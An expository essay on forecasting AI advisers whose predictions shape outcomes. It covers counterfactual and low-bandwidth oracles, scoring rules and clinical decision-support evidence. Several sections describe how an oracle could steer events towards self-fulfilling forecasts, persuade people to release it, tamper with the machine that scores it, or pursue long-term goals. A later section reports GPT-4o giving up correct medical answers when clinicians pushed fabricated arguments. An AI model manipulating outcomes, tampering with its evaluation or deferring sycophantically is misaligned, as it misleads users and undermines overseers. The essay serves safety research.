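Only an announcement of 50% matches the chance it produces, and its expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the adviser announces 100%, the real chance is 80%, so the forecast is 20 points too high, but its expected loss is only 0.20. Announcing 0% lowers the chance to 20% and also has an expected loss of 0.20. The accurate forecast gets the worst expected score because it leaves the outcome hardest to predict.

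An adviser whose forecast has no influence can reduce this uncertainty only by finding better evidence, but one whose forecast influences events can also push them towards an extreme. Either peace or war would work equally well. The adviser doesn't need to plan this. If a developer trains it by reinforcement learning on the scores of its published forecasts, extreme forecasts receive higher rewards and become more common.

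*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when predictions influence outcomes, the report with the best expected score generally doesn't match the expert's beliefs. In the paper's simulations, the error was often more than 5% to 10%. For yes-or-no questions, if the forecast's influence is limited, a different scoring rule can bring the best report as close as the developer likes to a self-consistent one, meaning one that matches the expert's beliefs once its own influence is taken into account. The paper shows that this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes.

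More than one forecast can be self-consistent, which leaves the adviser with a choice. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. A forecast of 10% would scare them off and make her chance of success 10%, while a forecast of 90% would attract money and make it 90%. Both forecasts have an expected Brier loss of 0.09, so accuracy gives the adviser no reason to choose the one that makes success likely. Heitzig worries that a capable system could use this freedom to bring about outcomes it happens to favour.

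### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the counterfactual oracle as a remedy. An oracle, in this field, is an AI that can only answer questions. They deliberately assumed the worst about it: that it is arbitrarily intelligent, and that at least one of its possible answers would get people to release it from their control. The procedure has five steps:

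1. Someone asks for the value of a measurable quantity, F, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. A random draw decides whether there is an erasure event, E.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits three months, looks up the price in a source that the developer chose beforehand, and gives the oracle a reward of S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule.

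The reward is therefore

R = I_E S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't.

To find the best answer, suppose S is the negative squared error, −(F − o)². Let m stand for E(F|E), the expected value of F given an erasure, and let v be the variance of F in that case. If P(E) is the probability of an erasure, the expected reward is

−P(E) × [(m − o)² + v].

Nobody reads o during an erasure, so the oracle's choice of o can't change m or v. It can only bring o closer to m, and its best answer is o = E(F|E). Rarer erasures lower the expected reward but don't change the best answer, because P(E) multiplies the rest of the expected reward.

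A manipulative answer earns no extra reward, because the reward depends on the answer only when nobody reads it. If people do read the answer, the reward is 0 whatever it contains.

### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the oracle's predictions, the companies make profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If investors and consumers do read a prediction, the company's profit is

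0.7 × (unread profit) + 0.6 × (prediction).

If the oracle publishes a prediction of 6 for the company with an unread profit of 6, the company makes 4.2 + 0.6 × 6, or 7.8. An oracle that learned from published predictions would treat 6 as too low. If it raised its prediction to 7.8, the profit would rise to 8.88, and it would keep raising its prediction until it matched the profit at 10.5, the solution of p = 4.2 + 0.6p.

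| | Prediction | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | 6 | 6 | 7.8 |
| Oracle scored on published predictions | 10.5 | 6 | 10.5 |

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle. Its error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones. More training couldn't have fixed this, because under this formula, publishing the profit that would occur if nobody read the prediction always makes the real profit 30% higher than predicted.

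The figure of 10.5 would be more useful to an investor who wants to know next year's profit. But that figure is right only because the oracle published it, and the reward that produced it also encourages manipulation. The counterfactual oracle avoids that reward by giving an honest answer about a different world where nobody consulted it.

### Is it the wrong world?

Heitzig objects that anyone who asks a question knows they will read the answer, so an answer that assumes otherwise "describes the wrong world". This is a serious fault in a profit forecast for investors, but it matters less to a doctor deciding whether to prescribe statins, who needs to know the patient's risk if the doctor doesn't act on a risk score. An analyst who asks how likely war is if the government carries on as before also wants an answer that assumes nobody reads it. The counterfactual oracle is therefore better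 suited to warnings than to forecasts of what will happen after people react to the forecast.

Developers could at least detect when the difference is large. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) suggests comparing the oracle's prediction assuming an erasure with its prediction without that assumption. For the company above, the two would be 6 and 10.5, a clear sign that publishing the prediction affects the outcome.

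*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests having a second copy of the AI judge whether revealing the first copy's answer might cause harm, without altering the answer. The first copy answers as if its output had no effect, for example because someone deletes it. The paper warns that if this assumption contradicts the training data, any answer could look valid. Actually deleting some outputs helps, because it provides cases in which the assumption is true.

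Heitzig's own solution is to predict the real world but report a set of probabilities instead of one. A fixed mathematical rule picks the set, so the oracle can't steer the outcome by choosing its answer. In the startup example, the chance of success is 40% if the oracle doesn't answer. The smallest set that fits the rule runs from 10% to about 26%, plus some isolated values up to 40%. A version that includes every self-fulfilling answer runs from 10% to 90%, and a founder could do little with a range that wide.

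### Random checks on an ordinary predictor

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes a counterfactual oracle as supervised learning that continues while people use the system. The developer picks some cases at random, hides the system's answers to them, labels them independently, and trains on those cases alone. The closest practical equivalent is a holdout set.

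Dai draws on the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who called the idea counterfactual oversight. Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* starts from two familiar weaknesses of supervised learning: training data go out of date, and they contain coincidental patterns that don't hold elsewhere. His remedy is to have the system answer each case before it is decided whether that case will become training data. If the system can't predict which cases will be chosen, it can't behave well on those and badly on the rest. Christiano considers this excessive for most present uses, and values it mainly as proof that there is a robust method that needs fairly few resources.

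Random selection isn't enough, because the label, like an expert panel's verdict, must not depend on the adviser's answer. Dai therefore keeps the answer in protected storage until people have finished labelling the case, though they may see the question.

How much secrecy a counterfactual oracle needs depends on whether the fact it predicts is already settled. Whether last week's version of a program crashes on an empty list is settled, so the programmer can read the AI reviewer's comment immediately, as long as the person or test that supplies the label doesn't see it. With a forecast of a coup, anyone who could affect the outcome must not see the forecast until the outcome is known. For code review, independent labelling therefore gives most of the benefit without any erasures.

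### Other oracles and repeated questions

People may still read one oracle's answer when another's is erased. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices in a world where people can't see its answer but can see the other oracle's.

In the company example, suppose investors turn to oracle B whenever an erasure hides oracle A's answer, and to A whenever an erasure hides B's. If B predicts b, the company makes 4.2 + 0.6b during A's erasures, so A learns to predict that. Likewise, if A predicts a, B learns to predict 4.2 + 0.6a. Both can be right only if a and b are 10.5, the self-confirming figure that the erasures should have prevented.

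Armstrong and O'Rourke foresaw a simple form of this and ruled out asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. That rule is easy to break because, as Rubi and Johannes point out, people want answers to all their questions and are likely to ask again in different words.

A shared random draw would solve both problems by hiding every oracle's answers on a topic until the outcome is known. A hospital or an intelligence agency could impose this on its own systems. Rival companies would have to agree to it, and nobody would then have an oracle's advice on the topic until the outcome was known.

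### Erasures are expensive

If erasures happen 1% of the time, a developer needs about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 training cases. Raising the rate to 10% cuts the number of questions to 10,000, but users lose one answer in ten. The learning curve in the company experiment doesn't show this tradeoff, because it counts only the erased predictions.

Developers could first train the oracle on old questions with known outcomes, and use erasures only to keep it up to date. Most of the learning would then happen without withholding advice from users. But Rubi and Johannes note that in such data the oracle's own answer never affected the outcome. A model trained on them might go on to predict either what happens when people read its answer or what happens when nobody does, and only the erasures train it to predict what happens when nobody does.

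The draw also has to include the important questions, and a higher budget can't ensure that. If a minister exempts every question about war, no answer about war ever earns a reward, so the oracle has no incentive to get those answers right. The exemption is reasonable because withholding those answers could cause harm, just as a hospital shouldn't withhold sepsis alerts for some patients.

Some questions also have no answer unless somebody tries the advice. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answer is useful only if doctors test the treatment when an erasure happens, without knowing what the oracle predicted. This adds little work if a trial is already under way. If doctors think the treatment is harmful, they can't ethically run the test, so there is no outcome to score the prediction against.

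### Does the oracle stop at the current question?

The proof that honest answers maximize the oracle's reward assumes that it pursues only its reward for the current answer. Training might instead produce a system with longer-term goals. Rubi and Johannes consider one that maximizes its total accuracy over all the questions it will ever answer. It would do best with a rapid stream of easy questions, and it could distort its current answer to get them. Erasures don't prevent this, because people still read most of the answers.

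This objection concerns large, general models that can reason about their own use. It has little force against a simple risk score, because a formula that combines age, blood pressure and smoking cannot represent the next patient, let alone influence who that will be.

Ordinary training gives some protection even there. Any distortion lowers accuracy on the erased cases, and training on those cases should tend to remove it. In the discussion below Dai's post, Christiano argues that most learning algorithms in use roughly optimize the score within each episode. Other participants warn against methods that keep whichever versions of a model do well over many episodes, because such methods directly reward long-term strategies. Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that models focus on the current question by default, but they know of no way to guarantee or test for this.

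In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a way to train a predictor and try to show that it is unlikely to develop long-term goals. They would train it on a fixed set of data and never use the consequences of its published answers to reward it or to choose between versions of it. Users could still ask what would happen if they published a particular forecast, so the predictor wouldn't be limited to predicting what happens when nobody reads its answer. If several forecasts would each come true once published, separate software would choose between them by rules that people can audit.

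Their main result is a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of training loss, before training begins to favour some over others. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These figures are invented, and the safety of a real system would depend on the actual values. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors. Their argument is plausible but theoretical, and for part of the system the paper only lists requirements.

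### Protecting the score

An oracle could also try to change the score itself. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected in a comment on Dai's post that a physical machine computes the score, and a sufficiently capable system might find a way to interfere with it. Dai replied that the risk should be much smaller if the machine only stores the answer and measures its distance from an independent label.

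Dai then identified a deeper difficulty, which is that the developer can't use scores to distinguish a model that optimizes for accuracy from one that optimizes for a low recorded error. The two behave identically as long as neither has an opportunity to tamper. Even the first might change the outcome to make its answer true. The developer wants a system that acts as if it had no influence on the label, and Dai came to think this was harder to train than the original post had suggested.

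For current systems, the practical precaution is to separate the adviser from whatever scores it. An adviser that outputs a single probability and has no tools on the machine that holds the labels has far fewer ways to cheat than Cursor's coding agent had.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a list of answers that its owners consider safe, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of companies on a stock exchange. If the question is which share will do best over the next week, the oracle names a company and gets a reward of 1 if that company's share comes first, 0 if last, and something in between otherwise.

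Unlike erasures, this lets every answer supply training data and lets people ask about advice they intend to follow. For example, a funder choosing a research project could pay for the oracle's pick and for another project drawn at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its pick did.

A short answer leaves no room for a persuasive argument, but hearing it can still lead people to make it true. If a trusted oracle answers "yes" when asked whether a bank will fail this month, customers may rush to withdraw their money and cause the failure. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it.

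They also warn against joining answers. Suppose a developer considers any message of up to 5 bits safe but needs a 10-bit answer, which has 1,024 possible values. Two oracles could each supply half, but if the developer can't score the first half before reading the second, the halves might combine into a dangerous message.

Showing a radiologist a probability without free text is a mild version of this restriction. It removes the means of persuasion, and a developer could combine it with erasures, which remove the reward for persuading.

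### When the forecast decides what people try

Many advisers forecast the result of each option, and someone then picks one. The developer sees only the chosen option's outcome, which gives advisers a new incentive to misreport their forecasts.

Suppose an adviser believes that peace plan A has a 60% chance of success and plan B has a 10% chance. A minister will pick the plan with the higher forecast, and the developer will score only the forecast for that plan. If the adviser is honest, the minister picks A, and the expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If the adviser puts A's chance at 5% but forecasts B honestly, the minister picks B, and the expected error falls to 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. The false forecast for A is never scored, because nobody tries A. The adviser's score improves because B's outcome is easier to predict.

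Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* gives an extreme version in which one option is certain to lead to a bad outcome. An adviser who recommends that option and predicts the bad outcome gets a perfect score.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, found a repair. The decision-maker has to give every option some chance of selection, and the developer has to divide each score by the chance that the option had. Suppose the minister picks the plan with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other plan 10% of the time. The adviser's expected loss is then:

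| | Honest: A 60%, B 10% | Talking A down: A 5%, B 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Minister always picks the higher forecast | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Minister picks it 90% of the time, no weighting | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Minister picks it 90% of the time, with weighting | 0.33 | 0.63 |

Random choice alone isn't enough, because the adviser still benefits from lying in the second row. With weighting, the lie about A is exposed only 10% of the time but counts ten times as much when it is. The adviser's expected loss is the same as if the minister had tried both plans and the developer had scored both forecasts. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per test. Students will prepare equally for every question if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

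This repair lowers the overall chance of success from 60% to 55%, because the minister sometimes picks the worse plan. Reducing the random share to 1% raises the chance to 59.5%, but the developer then has to multiply some scores by 100, which makes them very noisy. Chen and colleagues prove that the random choice is essentially unavoidable if a single score is to make honesty about every option strictly the best policy. The method could suit low-stakes choices that people make thousands of times, but no minister would pick a peace plan this way.

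### Alternatives to random choice

Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid the random choice by giving the adviser a share in the result. If the adviser earns 1 point when the chosen plan succeeds, it expects 0.6 from A and 0.1 from B, so it recommends A. Offering more shares at a range of prices also reveals how good the adviser thinks A is, because it buys until the price exceeds what it expects a share to pay. But they prove that no such scheme can strictly reward honesty about anything else, such as the chance of one particular outcome. Unlike a counterfactual oracle, the adviser also has a stake in events, so it gains from overstating a plan's prospects if doing so would help the plan succeed.

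*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses competition instead. Two advisers forecast the result of every option, and each one's score is its own accuracy minus its rival's. Plan B is easier to predict, but it is easier for both of them, so neither gains by steering the minister towards it. The paper proves that the minister can then get honest forecasts and always take the best option. In toy experiments, models trained this way didn't learn to influence outcomes even where the environment encouraged it. The proof assumes that the two advisers have the same beliefs, and for the options that the minister rejects, an adviser does as well by lying as by being honest.

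Honest forecasts can mislead if they leave out a distinction that matters to the decision. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a company deciding whether to replace its software. The old software has a 30% chance of failure and the new software has a 25% chance, so the new one looks better. But most failures of the old software would be minor and most failures of the new one would be major, and a company that knew this would keep the old software. A rule that scores forecasts only on whether the software fails doesn't penalize leaving this out.

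Hudson and colleagues propose adding a second adviser. When it adds a distinction that changes the decision, it gains reward and the first adviser loses reward. The first adviser then does best by including every distinction that matters and leaving out the rest. They prove that no reward for a single adviser can achieve this in general. They also tried the method with language models that chose a small set of software tests so that a weaker model could judge which of two programs was better.

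## What does the evidence from medicine show?

Filters trained on doctors' responses can remove about 40% of alerts, but nobody has shown that patients do equally well without those alerts. The best results come from mammography software that researchers tested against cancers found later. In a large Kenyan trial, clinicians fully followed only a fifth of an AI's most serious warnings, although experts approved of nearly all of them. No published trial seems to have compared two versions of the same system, one trained on ground truth and the other on human acceptance.

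### Why clinicians ignore alerts

Hospital software interrupts doctors with warnings about drug interactions, allergies and overdue vaccines, and doctors dismiss most of these warnings. An old review found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites that range, and *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* (Sperber, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) still uses it. For drug interactions alone, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026) reports override rates consistently above 90%. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which clinicians get so many warnings, many of them useless, that they stop responding to the useful ones.

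Ancker and colleagues examined about 1.6 million alerts sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders about recommended care and almost no drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. Nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert.

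This is a problem for using acceptance as a label. If a clinician would accept a reminder 25% of the time when it appears alone, a 30% drop for each extra reminder would reduce that to about 12% when two others appear beside it, even though the reminder would be just as correct. The study compared clinicians with each other, so it can't prove that the extra reminders caused the drop, but it shows that acceptance varies with what appears beside a reminder and who reads it.

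Clinicians also override alerts for many reasons. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, collected 85,886 comments that staff at Vanderbilt had left on alerts in a year. Comments on a flu vaccine alert included "out of season", "patient declined" and "defer to primary team". Only the first suggests a fault in the alert's medical advice. The last suggests that the alert was correct but went to the wrong doctor. In an earlier case, doctors kept dismissing a suggestion to give insulin because the patient was already taking it, and their comments led researchers to a logic error in the software. Without the comments, these overrides would all look the same in the log.

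### Filters trained on clinicians' responses

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, trained a model to filter alerts at a Taiwanese teaching hospital, using the doctor's decision to accept or reject each alert as the label. After removing duplicates, they had 6,453 prescriptions with alerts. The model's inputs were the patient's age and sex, the diagnosis, the drug, the department and the doctor's identity.

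The best model had an AUC of 0.94, which means that it would score a randomly chosen accepted alert above a randomly chosen rejected one about 94% of the time. Poly and colleagues suggest interrupting doctors only when the model predicts that they will accept the alert. The other alerts could appear without interrupting, or only in a weekly email. But the researchers tested the model's predictions on old records. They did not run the filter in the hospital, check whether the alerts were medically correct or measure what happened to patients.

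The model correctly identified 87% of the alerts that doctors accepted, so the filter would have held back about 13% of them. The model also uses the doctor's identity, so if one doctor dismisses nearly everything, it will predict more dismissals and the software will stop interrupting that doctor, who may be the one most in need of warnings.

*Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (Chen, Chokshi and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar filter used at New York University's hospitals, for an alert that reminded clinicians to offer the shingles vaccine. The label was positive if the clinician ordered the vaccine or interacted with the alert in any way, including by postponing or overriding it. Clinicians had interacted with the alert in 16% of visits and ordered the vaccine in response to 5% of alerts, so most of the positive labels probably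 didn't represent a vaccination.

The filter ranked upcoming appointments by the chance of a response and hid the alert for roughly the bottom half. In old data, clinicians had ignored 6,475 of the 6,490 alerts in that half. The team then switched the filter on and off in alternate weeks for six weeks:

| Weekly average | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 6,124 | 3,541 |
| Alerts that clinicians responded to | 1,162 | 1,118 |
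| Vaccine orders | 331 | 326 |

Alerts fell by 42%, and neither of the other differences was statistically significant. Vaccine orders are a more useful measure than clicks, because a patient benefits from the vaccine regardless of why the doctor ordered it. But three weeks in each condition is too short to rule out a loss of 30 vaccine orders a week, or about 9%, and the team didn't measure cases of shingles.

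The pilot gives no sign that seeing fewer useless alerts made clinicians pay more attention to the rest, as supporters of such filters hope it will. The response rate rose from 19% to 32%, but the number of alerts clinicians responded to didn't rise. The rate went up only because the filter had removed alerts that they were ignoring anyway.

### What happens to a correct alert that doctors dismiss?

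Suppose a hospital's software issues 1,000 warnings that a drug may damage a patient's kidneys. The drug will cause harm in 100 of these cases. Doctors are used to the warning and accept it only 2% of the time, regardless of the patient. A filter trained on their responses estimates a 2% chance of acceptance for each warning and hides all 1,000.

The immediate loss is small, because doctors would have acted on only two of the 100 dangerous cases. The filter harms those two patients, but the other 98 would have been harmed anyway. The larger loss is that the hospital can no longer see the problem. Without the filter, the log contained 980 dismissals, which someone might have investigated. The hospital could then have reworded the warning, sent it to a pharmacist or restricted it to patients with weak kidneys. With the filter on, the log is empty and the hospital's override rate improves.

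The missing responses also affect retraining. The New York filter retrained every day, but Chen and colleagues could not measure how clinicians would have responded to the alerts it hid, a problem known as selective labels. Showing a random sample of the hidden alerts would reveal whether clinicians still dismiss them, but not whether the warnings were correct.

A hospital can use the patient's record to check whether some alerts are correct. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* relies on evidence that the patient has tolerated the drug. If somebody with a recorded penicillin allergy took amoxicillin, a closely related drug, without a reaction, a new allergy warning is probably false, whether or not the doctor accepted it.

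Experts can also review the charts. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes a review of alerts from MedAware, a system that uses machine learning to detect prescribing errors. At two academic medical centres in Boston, reviewers judged 79.7% of a random sample of alerts to be clinically valid. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* reports that doctors in a hospital ward elsewhere accepted only 43% of MedAware's alerts. The settings differ, so the gap is only suggestive, but the doctors probably rejected some valid alerts.

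That second paper evaluates another system, MedGuard, and presents its 56.55% acceptance rate as a main result. The changes that followed acceptance included adding a missing diagnosis to the record, which may be worth doing but can leave the patient's treatment unchanged.

### Sepsis models that follow the doctor

A model can learn doctors' opinions even if nobody records whether they accept its advice. When a doctor suspects sepsis, they may order a blood culture, measure lactate (which can rise when the body is under strain) and start antibiotics. These actions enter the patient's record, so a model that uses the record can raise its estimate of the risk because the doctor is already worried.

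A doctor's suspicion can affect the label a model is trained to predict as well as the evidence it uses. Researchers often identify sepsis in old records partly by looking for orders for cultures and antibiotics. If a doctor missed a case and ordered neither, the patient may not count as having had sepsis.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on records of about 77,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020. The AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, but some of those came after doctors had begun to act. When the researchers excluded predictions made after signs of treatment, such as antibiotics, fluids or a blood culture, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

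Doctors probably recognize the obvious cases first, which makes the remaining predictions harder, but those are the cases where an alert could help. The records are also old, and the result may not apply to later versions of the model. The method, which scores only the predictions made before the first sign that a doctor suspects the disease, is still a good test for any new model.

Early predictions help patients only if someone acts on them. Sperber and colleagues studied an early warning score that Duke University's hospitals installed to identify patients whose condition might suddenly worsen, from sepsis or any other cause. The score predicted well, but nurses ignored its alert 86% of the time, and neither deaths nor unplanned transfers to intensive care changed. Nurses said they didn't understand how the score worked or how to respond to it. Some reported that the alert kept firing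 for the same patient after they had dismissed it.

One of Duke's hospitals responded by replacing the score with a model trained on its own patients, and the developers later set it to report a colour-coded risk at shift changes. Duke did not train a model to predict which alerts nurses would accept. Early warning scores can work. In a large analysis of Kaiser hospitals, which Sperber and colleagues cite, patients had a 16% lower risk of death where staff used one.

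### Mammography and the cancers found later

MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, measured what happened to women after screening, including cancers that the radiologists had missed. The final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, include the following figures, as reported in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*:

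| | Standard reading | Reading with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 74% | 81% |
| False positives | 1.4% | 1.5% |

Radiologists using the AI found more cancers with almost the same rate of false alarms. They also had 44% less reading to do, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review. The interval cancers in the AI group included fewer large tumours (38 against 48) and fewer of the aggressive types (43 against 59).

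*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* points out that the 12% fall in interval cancers wasn't statistically significant. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported reading was no worse than standard reading. The rise in the share of cancers found at screening was significant, but it is harder to interpret. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, yet only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. Chance may explain part of the gap. The other extra cancers might have appeared later, in which case finding them early could save lives, or they might never have caused any trouble. The expert panel behind the position paper thinks it more likely that they would have appeared later, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, but two years of follow-up is too short to confirm this.

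MASAI compared radiologists who had AI software with radiologists who didn't. The software's developers trained, validated and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. The trial is strong evidence that the software helps, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from the choice of training labels, because every woman in the AI group was screened with the same system.

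A study of Google's mammography system shows why the choice of test label matters. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports results for 115,973 old mammograms from five screening services in Britain's National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI detected 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist. It correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, slightly fewer than the radiologist's 95.2%.

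The AI also flagged 25% of the interval cancers. If the researchers had used the original screening result as the label, each of those detections would have counted as a false alarm. The researchers then ran the AI at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care, as in a silent trial. The new images differed enough from the old ones that they had to adjust the threshold for flagging a woman.

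Old records and silent trials cannot show what a further test would have found in women whom radiologists had cleared. The ScreenTrustMRI trial offered such a test, an additional MRI scan, after its AI picked out women with normal mammograms but a high predicted risk of cancer. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that those who had the scan had less than a fifth of the rate of "early detection failure". Acting on the AI's prediction gave these women a chance of an earlier diagnosis, even though radiologists had seen nothing wrong.

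England began a much larger screening trial in November 2026. It should include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### AI Consult in Kenya

A clinical officer in Nairobi examined a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. An AI tool displayed a warning to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. The officer told NPR that she would otherwise have missed it (*This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026).

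The yellow box came from AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a network of clinics. Green means no concerns, yellow means advice the clinician can choose to open, and red means a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Penda built the tool by giving GPT-4o written instructions, Kenyan guidelines and examples. It didn't train the model on its clinicians' responses or its patients' outcomes.

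Clinicians' reactions still influenced the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes early tests in which the tool raised too many red alerts about missing details in patients' histories. The requests for more detail were reasonable, but meeting all of them would have changed the clinics' routine too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Penda sensibly withheld some correct advice because people wouldn't follow it. A filter trained on clicks might have withheld the same advice without anybody considering the medical consequences.

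#### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in early 2025. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits. Without knowing which clinicians had the tool, 108 independent physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, differences of about 5.5 and 7 percentage points.

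When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference wasn't statistically significant. The physicians judged written notes, so some of the apparent improvement in care may have been better record-keeping. OpenAI also funded the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis.

During the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts resolved only slightly more of the problems than those who couldn't. Penda tracked this with a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one part of the notes was still red when last checked. The rate is an acceptance signal, but Penda used it to change the clinicians' behaviour, not the model's. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good. It then coached the clinicians, showed them how they compared with colleagues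 and praised those who used the tool well, and the rate fell substantially.

Penda saw from the low acceptance rate that something was wrong, then found through a separate check of the alerts that the main fault wasn't in the advice. Without that check, it could have spent the following weeks coaching people to follow bad advice or teaching the model to stop giving good advice.

#### What happened to patients

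A second trial measured patients' health more directly. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. A panel of family physicians judged the cases without knowing which group each patient was in.

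The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The AI may therefore have a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

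The AI group's notes again got better ratings, including for diagnosis and treatment plans. Patient satisfaction was the same in both groups. A developer can't tell from either measure whether more patients recovered. Unlike in the first study, clinicians had no extra incentives to follow the advice, which may have reduced any effect.

The trial also provides the clearest comparison between acceptance and expert opinion. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and what the clinicians did about them:

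| Panel's view of the advice | Alerts | Clinician's response | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 | Followed it fully | 195 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 | Followed it partly | 573 |
| Neutral | 40 | Didn't follow it | 232 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | | |

The panel approved of 918 alerts, and clinicians fully followed 195, so there were at least 723 good alerts that they didn't fully follow. A developer who counted only full compliance as acceptance would be teaching the model that most of its good advice was bad. If partial compliance also counted as acceptance, at least 150 good alerts would still count as rejected. The panel thought the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases.

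The panel's opinion isn't ground truth either. The panel approved 92% of the alerts, but the alerts didn't clearly reduce treatment failure. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so even correct advice may make little difference within two weeks.

### When the AI gives way to the doctor

Clinicians can also argue back, and a sycophantic model may then abandon a correct answer. Zhu, Pan and colleagues tested this with 308 exam-style medical questions in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026). In one experiment, GPT-4o answered each question, and a simulated clinician then said the answer was wrong and gave a different one. Sometimes the clinician claimed seniority, gave an argument or did both. The arguments for wrong answers were fabricated but plausible.

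| What the clinician added | Correct answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2% | 19.6% |
| Professional authority | 3.8% | 28.3% |
| An argument | 31.2% | 93.5% |
| Both | 38.7% | 97.8% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model can't reliably tell a valid argument from a fabricated one. That is fair, since it abandoned nearly a third of its correct answers when given bad arguments. But it accepted good arguments three times as often as bad ones, so it wasn't simply deferring. At these rates, responding to clinicians' arguments would make the model more accurate overall if clinicians are right in more than about a quarter of their disagreements with it, excluding cases where both are wrong. Making the model less likely to change its answers would protect some correct answers but also leave more wrong ones uncorrected.

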